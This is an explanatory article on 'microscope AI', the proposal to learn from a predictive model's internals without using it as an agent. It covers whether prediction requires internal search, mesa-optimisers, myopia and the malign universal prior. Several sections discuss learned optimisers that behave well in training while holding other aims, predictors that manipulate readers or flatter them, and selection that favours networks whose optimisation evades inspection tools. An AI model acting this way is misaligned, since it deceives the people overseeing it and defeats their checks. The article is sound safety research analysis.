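# Microscope AI: learning from what a predictive model knows without using it as an agent

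## What microscope AI is and who proposed it

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of a powerful machine learning system without letting the system act on the world. Researchers train a neural network to predict some body of data, use tools to examine what it has learned, and then make their own decisions based on what they find. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, liked to explain the idea using Google Translate. The service relies on a great deal of knowledge about both languages, but its users see only the translations. A microscope, in Olah's sense, would let them see the linguistic knowledge itself. Evan Hubinger (2019) recorded the comparison in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, and warned that the account was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

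A linguist with such an interface might look up how the network distinguishes two senses of a word, or which features of a sentence it associates with politeness, without having to request or rely on a translation.

### How the knowledge gets in

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The weights start out random, and the network's first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by means of a score called the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction was. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the usual loss is

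loss = −log p(the word that came next, given the words before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to that word. If the model gave the right word a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. At one in a hundred it is about 4.6, and at complete certainty it is zero. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the helpful direction:

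new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

This is gradient descent. The program repeats it over fresh stretches of text an enormous number of times.

Nobody teaches the network grammar during training. But a network that has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs will give the right word a higher probability than one that hasn't, so the small training steps tend to build something like that rule into the weights. Microscope AI relies on the knowledge about the data that a model gains by learning to predict, some of which the people who collected the data may not have. This knowledge may not be well organized, and people may not be able to find it in the model.

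When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anyone with the file can read them as a long list of numbers. Activations are the numbers the network computes during a forward pass, the computation that takes one input to one output, and they exist only while the network runs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes them as the combination of neurons firing in response to a given input. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the weights implement an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step until it reaches an output.

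### Agents, oracles and microscopes

Suppose a hospital trains a network on its patient records. It could build the network into an agent, a system that chooses actions by their expected results, and let the system order treatments. It could use the network as an oracle (some writers say "tool AI"), in which case a doctor would ask which treatment has the best odds and decide whether to follow the answer. Or it could use the network as a microscope. Its researchers would then study how the network represents the disease, without asking it any questions. They might notice that the network tracks a blood value no one had thought important, and would then test that value in the ordinary way.

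Google Translate is an oracle on this scheme because people run it for its answers. A microscope is valuable for what researchers learn by examining the inside of the network, so "microscope" describes a way of using a network more than a kind of network. A researcher could also examine the inside of a network that learned to act as an agent. The proposal nonetheless asks for a predictive model, a network trained only to predict data. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* explains in a footnote that more agent-like training set-ups seem more prone to produce a network that runs an optimisation of its own.

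### From a telescope to a safety proposal

The idea is older than the name, and it did not start as an idea about safety. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015) described work he had done mostly as an intern with Google's deep learning group. One example was a map of Wikipedia. A network had learned to predict which words occur in a given English article by representing each article as a list of numbers, with similar articles getting similar lists. Olah plotted a random sample of these lists in two dimensions. The map showed large regions for sport, music, films, species and science, which contained much smaller regions for narrow topics such as human proteins. He was not sure the map was very useful to anyone, but he was interested that he had learned something about Wikipedia by looking at a network.

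Olah compared visualising a network to looking through a telescope, which teaches an astronomer a little about the instrument and a great deal about the stars. Visualising a network, he wrote, "teaches us just as much, perhaps more, about the data itself". The essay also borrows an idea from the interface designer Bret Victor, that microscopes and telescopes adapt things outside human senses to human bodies, and that people might build tools that do the same for thoughts they cannot yet think. Olah expected computers to learn to make sense of kinds of data that people cannot. People could then either use the computers to help them understand that data or leave it to the machines.

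Another example in the essay shows a limitation of the method. Olah examined a network that translated English into French, at the point where it had read the whole English sentence and encoded it as a single list of numbers. The encoded sentences were arranged mostly by their first word rather than by meaning. Olah suggested that this was because the network was about to produce its first French word, so the encoding emphasized the information needed for that word. If so, the finding is about how the network works and contains little about English. Olah's remark that a scratch on a telescope's lens is highly visible applies here, although a scratch is not always easy to recognize as one. Anyone who hopes to learn about the world from the inside of a model has to distinguish features of the world from artifacts of the model.

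Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen (2017) contrasted two views of AI in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, and the later proposal relies on that contrast. In the usual view, they argued, people outsource their thinking to an oracle that solves problems for them. They preferred a view in which the machine gives people new concepts to think with. Their main example was a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which could draw a letter of 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 numbers) from a description of only 40 numbers. To find how the network represented boldness, they subtracted the average description of some non-bold fonts from the average description of some bold ones. Adding a little of the difference to any font's description made that font bolder.

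The result was better than thickening the strokes. As the letter A grew heavier, the tool moved the crossbar down and filled in the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which kept the enclosed white space open and the letter legible. Professional designers follow the same principle, which the network had learned from examples alone. Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the principle remained implicit. They recognised it by comparing the letters the tool drew, and they wanted a model that would make such principles explicit by itself. They also gave examples of missing or wrong knowledge. Many of the generated fonts lacked the tail on the capital Q. In some models of faces, adding a smile also made the face more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures.

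Nick Cammarata, a colleague of Chris Olah's, coined the term "microscope AI". It reached a wider audience through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which gave the idea the role it still has in an argument about safety. According to this account, Olah thought that people worried about advanced AI had accepted too readily that somebody must build agents. One could instead train a predictive model on a large amount of data, inspect it, and use the insights to inform one's actions, "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". Olah hoped for four benefits from research on the insides of networks and ranked microscope AI as the least important. He also doubted that it could compete with agents.

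Six months later the idea appeared again as a procedure. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, stated it in two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data of interest, and check with transparency tools along the way that it "isn't performing any optimization".
2. Study the model with the same kind of tools to find out what it has learned about the data, and let people base their decisions on that knowledge.

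Transparency tools are methods for finding out what a network represents and computes. The check in the first step is for whether the trained network carries out its own optimisation when it computes, by trying out options and keeping the one that scores best on some objective. This is separate from the optimisation done in training, where gradient descent searches for weights that give a low loss. A network that runs its own search is called a mesa-optimiser, or more plainly a learned optimiser. Training shapes the objective of that search only indirectly, so the objective may differ from anything the developers wanted. Hubinger's proposal is to allow no such search at all, rather than try to make sure its objective is a good one. Developers would look for any optimisation beyond plain predictive modelling and halt if they found it. Researchers disagree about whether a capable predictor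 can do without optimisation, and Hubinger calls it an open question whether prediction and optimisation can be told apart.

The check is new in the 2020 version. In 2019 Hubinger described a predictive model, an inspection and a use for the results, but no test that the model must pass first. The 2020 version also uses the knowledge only to guide people, whereas the earlier one allowed it to feed into an automated process. These changes may be Hubinger's more than Olah's, since Hubinger warns in the 2020 survey that he describes each approach in a version chosen for analysis, which its proponents might not endorse. If no one could verify the absence of optimisation in a large network, the 2020 proposal would fail at its first step. Olah's looser idea would still be a way of learning things, but with a weaker claim to be safe.

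### Reverse compilation and the interpretability curve

Both versions assume that people can come to understand a network thoroughly, and Olah, unlike many others concerned with AI safety, believed that they could. He compared the work to reversing compilation. A compiler turns a program that a person can read into machine code that hardly anyone can. Training produces something like the machine code directly, and the interpreter would have to recover a readable program from it. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* says that this program might be gigantic, and compares it to the entire Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code. But people could understand it, and it would be faithful, meaning that it would match what the network really computes. Much other work on explaining networks aims only for an approximate account of what a network does in particular cases.

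Olah based his view largely on his experience with networks that classify images, where he kept finding meaningful features and saw no barrier except effort, even if that meant inspecting every neuron. Later results are mixed. Researchers did work out that a small network does modular addition using a Fourier transform, which nobody had expected. But more than five years after the Linux comparison, a review by Sharkey and colleagues reported that individual neurons are a poor unit to study, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The review also called it uncertain how far the computations of real networks can be reduced to clean symbolic code, or how long that code would be.

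Olah drew a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they grow stronger. It starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. It then falls, he conjectured, because mid-strength networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer and models get easier to interpret again. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to last until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien, making models harder and harder to interpret. Hubinger suggested that this final decline might only reflect the limits of an unaided human, and that with AI assistance, interpretability might hold steady or even keep rising.

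The curve is based on a hunch, and no one measured its axes. The only comparison offered in support of the climb is between two image classifiers, both far below the level at which the second fall is supposed to begin. The curve also implies a problem for microscope AI, which is useful when it shows people what they do not already know. A network whose concepts are all familiar to humans has the least to teach them. The most valuable discoveries should therefore be in the alien region, where networks become hard to read. Olah did hope that people could still learn such concepts, with increasing effort.

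### What else goes by the name

By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues report, people sometimes used "microscope AI" more loosely, for any use of interpretability to discover knowledge. In this sense, researchers train a network to model a data set, then study the network to see which patterns it found. Their examples include a network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions, which revealed how defendants' faces affect the judgments, and another that revealed previously unknown features of immune cells' shape that predict which proteins the cells express. This is a scientific method with no promise of safety. Researchers don't have to check for optimisation first or refrain from running the model for its answers afterwards. Some of the examples would not qualify under Hubinger's two steps. AlphaZero, the chess program from which researchers extracted new concepts for grandmasters, learned by playing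 to win and searches through possible moves as it plays. In another example, a language model turned psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, which is closer to using the model's output than to looking inside it.

A success in biology or chess can therefore show that the second step, extracting knowledge from the network, is sometimes feasible. It is evidence about the first step only if someone also checked the network for optimisation.

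Inspecting a model before its developers release it uses much the same tools as microscope AI, but for nearly the opposite purpose. The inspectors want to know whether the model is fit to run, and if it passes, people will run it. Olah listed the two separately among his four benefits, with auditing before deployment first, as a chance to throw a bad model away and start again, and microscopes last. Audits are still relevant to microscope AI because they test whether transparency tools can find what a model contains, which microscope AI also depends on.

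OpenAI Microscope has little to do with microscope AI, despite the similar name. It is a website where OpenAI published visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight image models (the announcement also says nine). The site is a reference for people who study neural networks, not a proposal for how to use advanced AI. A researcher who claims that a neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector can link to all three neurons, and others can check the claim in seconds. Cammarata, Carter and Olah all contributed to the site, which helps to explain why people confuse the two.

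### Two meanings of "without running it"

People often describe microscope AI as learning from a model without running it, but "without running it" can mean two things. Strictly, it means that no one gives the model an input after training, so researchers must work from the weights alone. More loosely, it means that researchers give the model as many inputs as they like to observe its activations, but never rely on its outputs for an answer or an action.

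Most of the work described so far is microscope AI only in the loose sense, because it involves running the model. Olah needed English sentences as input to make his picture of the translation network, and Carter and Nielsen had to generate letters to see what their bolding direction did. Olah's maps of individual words are an exception, because in such a network the list of numbers for each word is a row of the weights, which one can read from the file. Neither of Hubinger's accounts forbids inputs. The 2019 account uses the loose meaning, requiring only that a microscope's usefulness not come from its output.

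The strict and loose meanings differ in both difficulty and safety. Under the strict meaning, the trained network computes nothing while researchers study it, so no search can take place inside it, but they give up every method that depends on activations. Under the loose meaning, they have far more to examine, but whatever the network computes when it runs, including any search, happens during the study. Even the strict meaning covers only the time after training. Each step of gradient descent needs a forward pass to compute the loss, so the training program has already run the model an enormous number of times before anyone studies it.

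## The argument over whether prediction needs optimisation

The first step of Hubinger's procedure assumes that a network can become very good at predicting its data without running a search of its own. This assumption has some intuitive appeal, since a weather forecasting program computes how pressure and moisture will develop without comparing possible storms to find the best one. A network that had learned enough in the same way would contain a world model, meaning a representation of how the things in its data behave, but nothing resembling a goal.

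In theory, prediction is easy to separate from the choice of actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes two standard pictures of an agent, one from economics and one from neuroscience. Both include a fixed world model, a changing belief about the present state of the world, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Without the policy, the other two parts can still predict. The paper notes in a footnote that a fixed world model is somewhat unrealistic, since real agents also revise theirs as they learn. Trained networks are harder to separate this way, because gradient descent doesn't assemble them from labelled parts and might produce a search procedure inside them if that lowers the loss.

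*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. This leaves open the converse question of whether a capable world model needs anything like an agent.

### What counts as optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the definition behind the term "learned optimiser". It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, however it behaves from the outside. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water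 in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible shapes. Likewise, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers usually don't optimise anything themselves.

The same paper concedes that it is hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer, because nobody has a general and precise definition of the term and interpretability is limited. A year later Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, proposed a check that requires telling whether a model is an optimizer.

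Abram Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that the definition covers only half of what people mean by optimisation, the half Demski calls selection. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it was, and try again, and only the final choice matters. A heat-seeking missile is an example of the other half, control. It has a single flight, and each turn changes which turns are possible later. It may even use a simple world model to track its target and still steer by a formula, without comparing plans. A thermostat controls a room's temperature with simpler machinery. Demski sees plants as similar to very complicated thermostats, because they achieve difficult things in difficult surroundings even though no part of the plant represents the target.

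Chess programs both control the course of a game and choose each move by searching through possible continuations. Such a search is the best known way to build a powerful controller, but Demski suspects that systems start to look like agents before they contain an explicit search. Demski has no formal version of the distinction between control and search, and wonders whether it separates two kinds of system or only two ways of analysing the same system.

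Alex Flint defines an optimising system by its behaviour alone, as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. Builders on a construction site fit the definition because they will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight. Billiard balls don't fit, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A tree qualifies, although it would be odd to ask which part of it does the optimising. A network that detects whether a picture contains a face is not an optimising system under this definition.

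Whether a predictive model counts as an optimiser depends on which of these definitions is used. A model whose outputs nobody uses can't control anything or pull its surroundings towards a target, so it isn't an optimiser under Demski's notion of control or Flint's definition, whatever it computes inside. Hubinger's check is stricter because it requires that the model do no internal search. However, it would miss a network that had learned to steer by formulas, as the missile does. That would matter little while people only inspected the network, but it would matter a good deal if someone later connected it to something it could steer.

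### Three claims in one objection

Some critics reply that machine learning is optimisation from beginning to end, which would make a predictor without optimisation a contradiction in terms. This objection conflates separate claims about training, inference and people.

Training a predictive model does involve optimisation, but this does little to weaken the case that the model itself needn't optimise. The search over weights ends when training does. Like a bottle cap, the finished network is a product of optimisation but isn't necessarily an optimiser. Training affects whether the finished network performs a search of its own, but doesn't by itself determine this.

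Inference is the step from evidence to a belief about what lies behind it, and the finished network may do it every time it runs. A good test case is a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with the probabilities that link them. Message passing is a method for updating such a net: each variable sends its neighbours a summary of what the evidence implies for them. Take the smallest possible net, a disease and a test. One patient in a hundred has the disease, and the test comes out positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 5 per cent of the healthy. After a positive result, the probability of disease is

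0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

There is no search in that, only multiplication and division. Yet the same number is also the solution of an optimisation problem. Write q for a candidate belief about the hidden cause z, and x for the evidence, and define

F(q) = sum over z of q(z) × [log q(z) − log p(x, z)]

F is lowest exactly when q equals the correct probability of each cause given the evidence. A program could try every value of q from 0 to 1, keep the one with the lowest F, and also arrive at 0.15. That program would be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the program that used the formula would not. Ordinary message passing in a net without loops is like the formula in that it takes a fixed number of sums and products. A common variant looks for the most probable explanation by taking a maximum at each step, so it does select among options.

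Language models may do something like this when they pick up a pattern from examples in their input. Commenters on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post about what search inside current networks would look like, cited experiments in which transformers (the type of network behind most language models) behaved as if they ran gradient descent on such examples. Another participant in the discussion thought the evidence was inconclusive.

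So the claim about inference is relevant to the finished model. But the objective in these cases is a belief that fits the evidence, and neither program does anything to change the patient's health. Developers who had to halt whenever they found this kind of optimisation might have to halt for almost any network that reasons from evidence, including many that no one has reason to fear. Hubinger's "any optimization" has to mean something narrower for the check to be useful.

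The claim about people is more serious. Much of the data worth understanding comes from people who were looking for the best answer to something, and a model may have to repeat their search to predict what they found. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, with internal motives for making one decision over another. They add that a system that can reason about optimisation can probably reuse that machinery to optimise. This would apply well beyond data about people, since a model of how people think also helps predict what they write on other subjects. Unlike the claim about training, this one concerns what the finished network computes, and it gets stronger as the predictions improve.

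### Queries that call for a search

Hubinger stated the difficulty in terms of the questions that a world model can answer. One example was "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x". If A cares about outcomes according to a utility u, the answer is the action a that maximises

sum over outcomes o of p(o | a, x) × u(o)

where p(o | a, x) is the probability of outcome o if A takes action a in state x. A model that supplies only these probabilities leaves the search to its users, who can ask about each action in turn and compare the results themselves. A model that answers the question about the best action has to do the comparing, or something equivalent. Hubinger thought it quite likely that any world model that admits such queries implicitly runs an optimisation algorithm. A "pure" world model would then have to exclude them, estimate the answers without optimisation, or make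 them safe in some other way.

Questions that require optimisation are hard to exclude. If a record of a chess game breaks off just before a grandmaster's move, predicting the next entry comes close to finding the best move. Never running the finished model doesn't avoid the problem, because training on chess games has already shaped its weights to answer such questions.

Developers could leave human choices out of the data. STEM AI, another of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's survey, does roughly this by training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, so that it doesn't need to model people. However, the data would still contain problems to solve, and a model that has to predict the last line of a proof may need to find the proof.

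In an online discussion of microscope AI, a commenter named Ofer imagined a model that has to predict how Apple's share price will change at a certain moment, using data up to that moment. Apple is revealing a new iPhone that day, and developing it required solving a difficult technical problem. A sufficiently powerful model might search for solutions to that problem to calculate the probability that Apple's engineers had found one. Ofer asked how a model that does no search would arrive at that probability.

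A model could make an estimate with less computation. It might use Apple's record with earlier phones and the orders that its suppliers report to arrive at, say, 70 per cent. If events of this kind do happen 70 per cent of the time, the average loss on them is about 0.61. A model that solved the engineering problem could do better, but its loss wouldn't reach zero, because finding a solution wouldn't show whether the engineers had found one in time. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so training on them would only weakly reward the search for a solution. The example is convincing for arbitrarily high accuracy, which is what Ofer asked about, but a merely good predictor of share prices could probably do without solving the engineering problem.

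### A courier with eight stops

A smaller problem makes it possible to count. A courier leaves a depot, visits eight stops and returns, always by the shortest closed tour. The model receives the distances between all the places and has to predict the tour. (Where two tours tie, assume that the courier follows some fixed rule.)

A tour can visit the eight stops in 8! = 40,320 orders. Each tour has the same length in reverse, so there are 20,160 distinct tours. Nine places have 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 distances between them, and if each distance can take ten values, there are 10^36 possible tables of distances. A network could not memorise the answers to all of them. If it had a trillion weights and stored one answer in each, it would cover one table in 10^24. Treating tables as the same when they differ only in the names of the stops would divide the number of tables by 40,320 at most, which leaves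 more than 10^31.

The network therefore has to work out the tour. It could add up the nine distances of every tour and keep the smallest total, which is plainly an internal search. It could also use dynamic programming, which builds the answer in stages. For every set of stops already visited, and every stop at which the courier might have ended up, it would record the shortest route so far. It can fill in the 1,024 entries this requires in eight rounds, then add the trip home. This takes far less computation, but it still compares routes by length and keeps the shortest.

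Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour a network that does this. One is compression. Training tends to prefer simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes has a much shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze. A network might therefore learn the general method even if it only ever saw a single maze. The other reason is a small model of where the work of optimisation gets done. They measure this work in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates, and write the amount available for each case as

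(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total effort available to training, N is the number of different cases, x is the amount of search the network does itself on each case, and f(x) is the effort training needs to produce a network capable of that search. Training has to spread its effort over all N cases, whereas the network can apply all of x to each case. They assume that training settles on the x that makes the sum largest.

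As an invented example, let P be 100 and f(x) be x squared. With two cases, the best x is 1, and training contributes 49.5 of the 50.5 bits per case. With twenty cases, the best x is 10, so training goes entirely into building the search, which contributes all ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One of them, that each case needs a completely different answer, is especially doubtful for the courier, because distance tables have a lot in common and a network could exploit that without comparing whole tours.

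### Whether heuristics would do

One rule of thumb is to go to the nearest stop not yet visited. It is quick and often gives a decent route, but it can miss the shortest one even with three stops on a straight road. If the stops are 1 kilometre east, 2 kilometres west and 5 kilometres east of the depot, a courier following the rule goes 1 kilometre east, then back to the western stop, then to the far eastern one and home. This route is 16 kilometres long, while the shortest is 14.

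A rule can help a predictor without being right every time. A model that gave all 20,160 tours the same probability would have a loss of about 9.9. If some heuristics reliably narrowed the field to ten equally likely tours, the loss would fall to 2.3. The model would get most of the possible improvement without comparing complete tours, and finding the exact answer would reduce the loss by only the remaining 2.3. Real couriers are also not optimal. They have favourite streets and take lunch breaks, and a model of an actual courier might gain more from learning those habits than from solving the routing problem. The same is true of much other human behaviour.

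*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that current networks probably rely mostly on heuristics rather than search. The post compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper search and relies on heuristics, many of which came from longer searches in the past. A forward pass is similarly limited because it has a fixed number of steps, and the usual architectures can't keep repeating a layer until a search is finished. A step-by-step algorithm would need a separate copy in each layer, which seems like a poor use of space.

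The post also mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go and normally combines a network with a tree search. Without the search, the network still plays very well, though it is much weaker than the full program. The example parallels the courier because the network was trained partly to predict which moves the search would prefer, and it learned to predict this optimiser's choices well. But the post notes that good play doesn't show whether the network relies on heuristics or simulates moves internally, and researchers have since reported signs of look-ahead inside some game-playing networks.

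One commenter disputed the argument from limited space, replying that a network able to do many things at once has room to repeat a search step in every layer if that step lowers the loss on many different tasks. The courier example partly supports this reply. A wide enough network could add up all 20,160 tours in parallel and find the shortest in fifteen rounds of pairwise comparison. But with twenty stops there are more than 10^18 tours, and no network is that wide. Limited depth therefore permits small searches in one forward pass but rules out large, open-ended ones. A language model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning and reading it back, but people who only inspect a model don't need to let it do that.

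The post makes a prediction about the knapsack problem that could settle part of the argument. The problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, and textbooks solve it by recursion or dynamic programming. The post predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems will use heuristics that resemble parts of these methods, but will not rediscover either one. A commenter expected the opposite for networks with enough layers. A participant who planned to run the test said that finding dynamic programming in the networks would change their view quite a bit.

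The post's most troublesome claim for microscope AI is that there is no sharp line between search and heuristics. For example, the courier's rule of thumb compares distances at every stop and picks the smallest, which is a search over next stops with an explicit score, even though the rule never compares whole tours. The post expects each generation of models to do a little more of this, with no point at which optimisation begins. It also reports growing pessimism about finding a general tool that could tell whether a model is optimising. Applied literally to networks like these, Hubinger's check would probably stop every capable model, and a more lenient version would need a threshold that no one has defined.

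### Search inside a passive model

Someone else answered Ofer's question by giving up the ban on search. They suggested that the model might use optimisation but still have a passive relationship to the world overall, as GPT-3 does compared with an imagined machine that turns everything into paperclips. They had only medium confidence in this answer, but it is reasonable. The courier network searches for the shortest tour and uses the result to forecast what the courier will do. The preference for short tours is the courier's. If the data came from a courier who liked long drives, training would produce a network that searched for long tours and reported those instead.

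Demski argues that training on predictions should tend to produce this kind of passivity. When beliefs and reality differ, a predictor should change the beliefs, and *Partial Agency* describes this as optimising for truth "only in one direction". The usual way of training predictors encourages this because the training program scores each answer separately. Suppose a network could make a later question easier by giving a slightly worse answer now. Training would penalise the worse answer at once. The later gain would strengthen whichever parts of the network answered the easy question, whether or not they had helped to make it easy. Only the parts responsible for the manipulation would be penalised, so other parts would tend to displace them.

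Demski called these thoughts very rough intuitions and warned against taking them as an argument that no learned optimiser will appear. If one did appear, it could behave perfectly on the training data while having quite different aims. It might also capture the benefits of its strategy, because the rest of the network would not be capable enough to share them.

Hubinger's position moved towards this reply. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger wrote with several colleagues, accepts that people can steer a predictor towards different optimisation targets, and even counts this as an advantage. They hope that a network will come to have prediction as its only objective, which seems likelier than for most other objectives because prediction is so simple. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) similarly argues that a predictor can model agents, and even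 forecast the effects of its own answers, without having been optimised to bring those effects about. It leaves open whether training might produce dangerous predictors before it produces an accurate one.

Training might still produce an optimiser if it favours simplicity. A detailed model of the world is enormous, and a procedure that works out the details when it needs them could be much simpler. Such an optimiser would build its world model as it runs, and many different objectives would give it a reason to predict well during training. If training favours speed, a network that already contains the world model has the advantage. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expected that, in general, pressure for short descriptions would favour learned optimisers and pressure for quick computation would work against them. Gradient descent also has to reach the optimiser by small steps that each lower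 the loss, and half of a search algorithm may not lower it at all.

Hubinger also cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that there might be deceptive optimisation in the limit of perfect prediction. No computer can reach that limit, and Hubinger allows that practical approximations could be completely fine.

None of this proves either side right. The case that a very accurate predictor of skilled people would do some search seems strong, since it has to work out the courier's exact tour somehow. The case that such a network would have aims of its own is much weaker. Training would have to produce a general optimiser with an objective other than prediction, and the arguments show that this is conceivable but not how likely it is.

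### What "no optimisation" can still mean

The claim that prediction never needs optimisation is hard to defend for a model that predicts expert problem-solving almost perfectly on new cases. It is easier to defend when the data doesn't come from anyone searching for a best answer, as with a network that predicts tides. Developers could restrict the model's task, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest as a way to make learned optimisers less likely, or accept a less accurate model that relies on heuristics. Either choice gives up some knowledge, and this may be the same knowledge about difficult problems that made microscope AI attractive.

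Under the strict meaning of "without running it", the claim is trivially true during the study. But the weights may still encode a search procedure, which would run if somebody ran the model.

The most useful surviving version of the condition allows search inside the model as long as the search only serves to predict something outside it, and nothing selects the model's outputs for their effects. A very capable predictor might meet that condition. Inspection would be harder, though, because finding a search would no longer be a reason to halt. Inspectors of the courier network would have to show that it compares tour lengths only to predict what the courier will do, and that it uses the winning tour only in the forecast.

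## Arguments about the dangers of a model that is only inspected

A network that searches only to predict could still do harm if people relied on its forecasts or connected it to something it could steer. Under microscope AI, people study its internals instead. In the discussion of Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that this might be safer, mainly because the system does not model the downstream consequences of its own outputs.

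A system that never predicts the effects of its own outputs can't choose words for their effect on a listener, so Byrnes thought this would automatically rule out manipulation and deceit. Agents have to predict these effects, because a robot can't vacuum a floor without predicting what its motors will do. An oracle may or may not predict them. Byrnes mentions an oracle that picks whichever answer will bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth. Its aim is kind, but it has to predict the user's reaction, and it could use the same skill to do harm. Another oracle might know just as much about the world and never apply that knowledge to its own answers.

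Hubinger replied that "myopia" was meant to do exactly this. In the 2020 survey, Hubinger calls a model myopic if it determines its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer a certain group of people would give, and non-myopic if it does so by the output's consequences. A network that compares delivery tours to forecast a courier's route is myopic, but it would stop being myopic if it skewed today's forecast to make the courier easier to predict tomorrow. A myopic model can therefore search internally, whereas Hubinger's microscope procedure bans all optimisation. Hubinger also hoped that inspectors might find it easier to verify myopia than to catch deception directly.

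### An interface built after training

The only way Byrnes saw to get this feature was to build the interface separately and keep it out of the training objective. Training then adjusts the weights only to predict the data, and readers' reactions don't affect them. If developers instead trained a network to explain itself and readers scored the explanations, gradient descent would strengthen whatever raised the scores, including flattery and false confidence. This could happen even if the network didn't model its readers, so the feature rules out less than Byrnes suggested unless the training is also right.

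The commenter Gurkenglas wrote that oracles need some incentive to give useful answers, whereas "microscopes cannot help but understand". Ofer, the commenter with the Apple example, objected that training also rewards a microscope for answering a question, such as which word comes next. Developers would therefore still need a safe training procedure, and Byrnes agreed that nobody knew whether one existed.

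The separation can also break down by accident. If developers train ten networks and keep the one whose contents most impress readers, they are selecting for an effect on readers, although far more weakly than gradient descent would. Hubinger's rule is to halt whenever the tools find optimisation. If developers then try again, they create a similar selection pressure, which favours networks in which the tools find none.

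### Why a perfect predictor might be hostile

Christiano's argument about deceptive optimisation in the limit of perfect prediction dates from 2016. It concerns an imaginary predictor that uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains in plainer terms. The predictor considers every possible computer program and gives the short ones more weight. The weight of a string of data x is

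M(x) = sum over all programs that print x of 2^(−length of the program in bits)

After seeing 0101, the predictor compares M(01011) with M(01010) and divides its confidence in that proportion. A program that is ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. The time a program takes to run makes no difference, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can outweigh a longer one that simulates a single room. According to the argument, this lets strangers into the predictions:

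1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction for which cell to read as output would fit into about 16 bytes, and allows for anything from 10 to 1,000.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They realise that a predictor in some other universe may be running their world as one of its programs, and reading certain places in it as output.
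3. They work out which data such a predictor has probably seen, and write those data in the places it is likely to read. Their program then predicts correctly and keeps its weight while other programs lose theirs.
4. When somebody is about to make an important decision, they write something false that serves their own aims. The predictor passes it on as a forecast.

Xu argues that a program that tells the truth and then switches to lying need not be longer than one that stays truthful, because the inhabitants decide on the switch themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. The honest program also needs extra length to specify our universe and pick out the right camera or keyboard in it. Xu estimates the information about an important decision at a million bytes or more, and specifying a simple extra universe takes very few bytes by comparison.

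Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think the comparison favours the opposite conclusion. They argue that the inhabitants must also guess our world, and the right place in it, out of all the worlds worth deceiving. A shorter program could draw at random from those same worlds without any inhabitants. Christiano defended the original argument in the debate under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He argued that a civilisation that wants to be read could arrange star-sized clumps of matter or build a quadrillion cameras, whereas nobody designed an ordinary camera to be easy for the underlying program to read. The reply was that the inhabitants never learn which places the program reads, so their guesses can't be better than the true odds. Christiano answered that they can write in many places at once.

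Cole Wyeth (2025) describes moving from scepticism to partial agreement in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer, or that its observations come from a robot's sensors rather than the inside of a star, so extra bits are needed to specify this. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers needs fewer extra bits because it already implies part of that information. But the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligence fairly early, contain vast computing power and have inhabitants who care a lot about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign "in practice".

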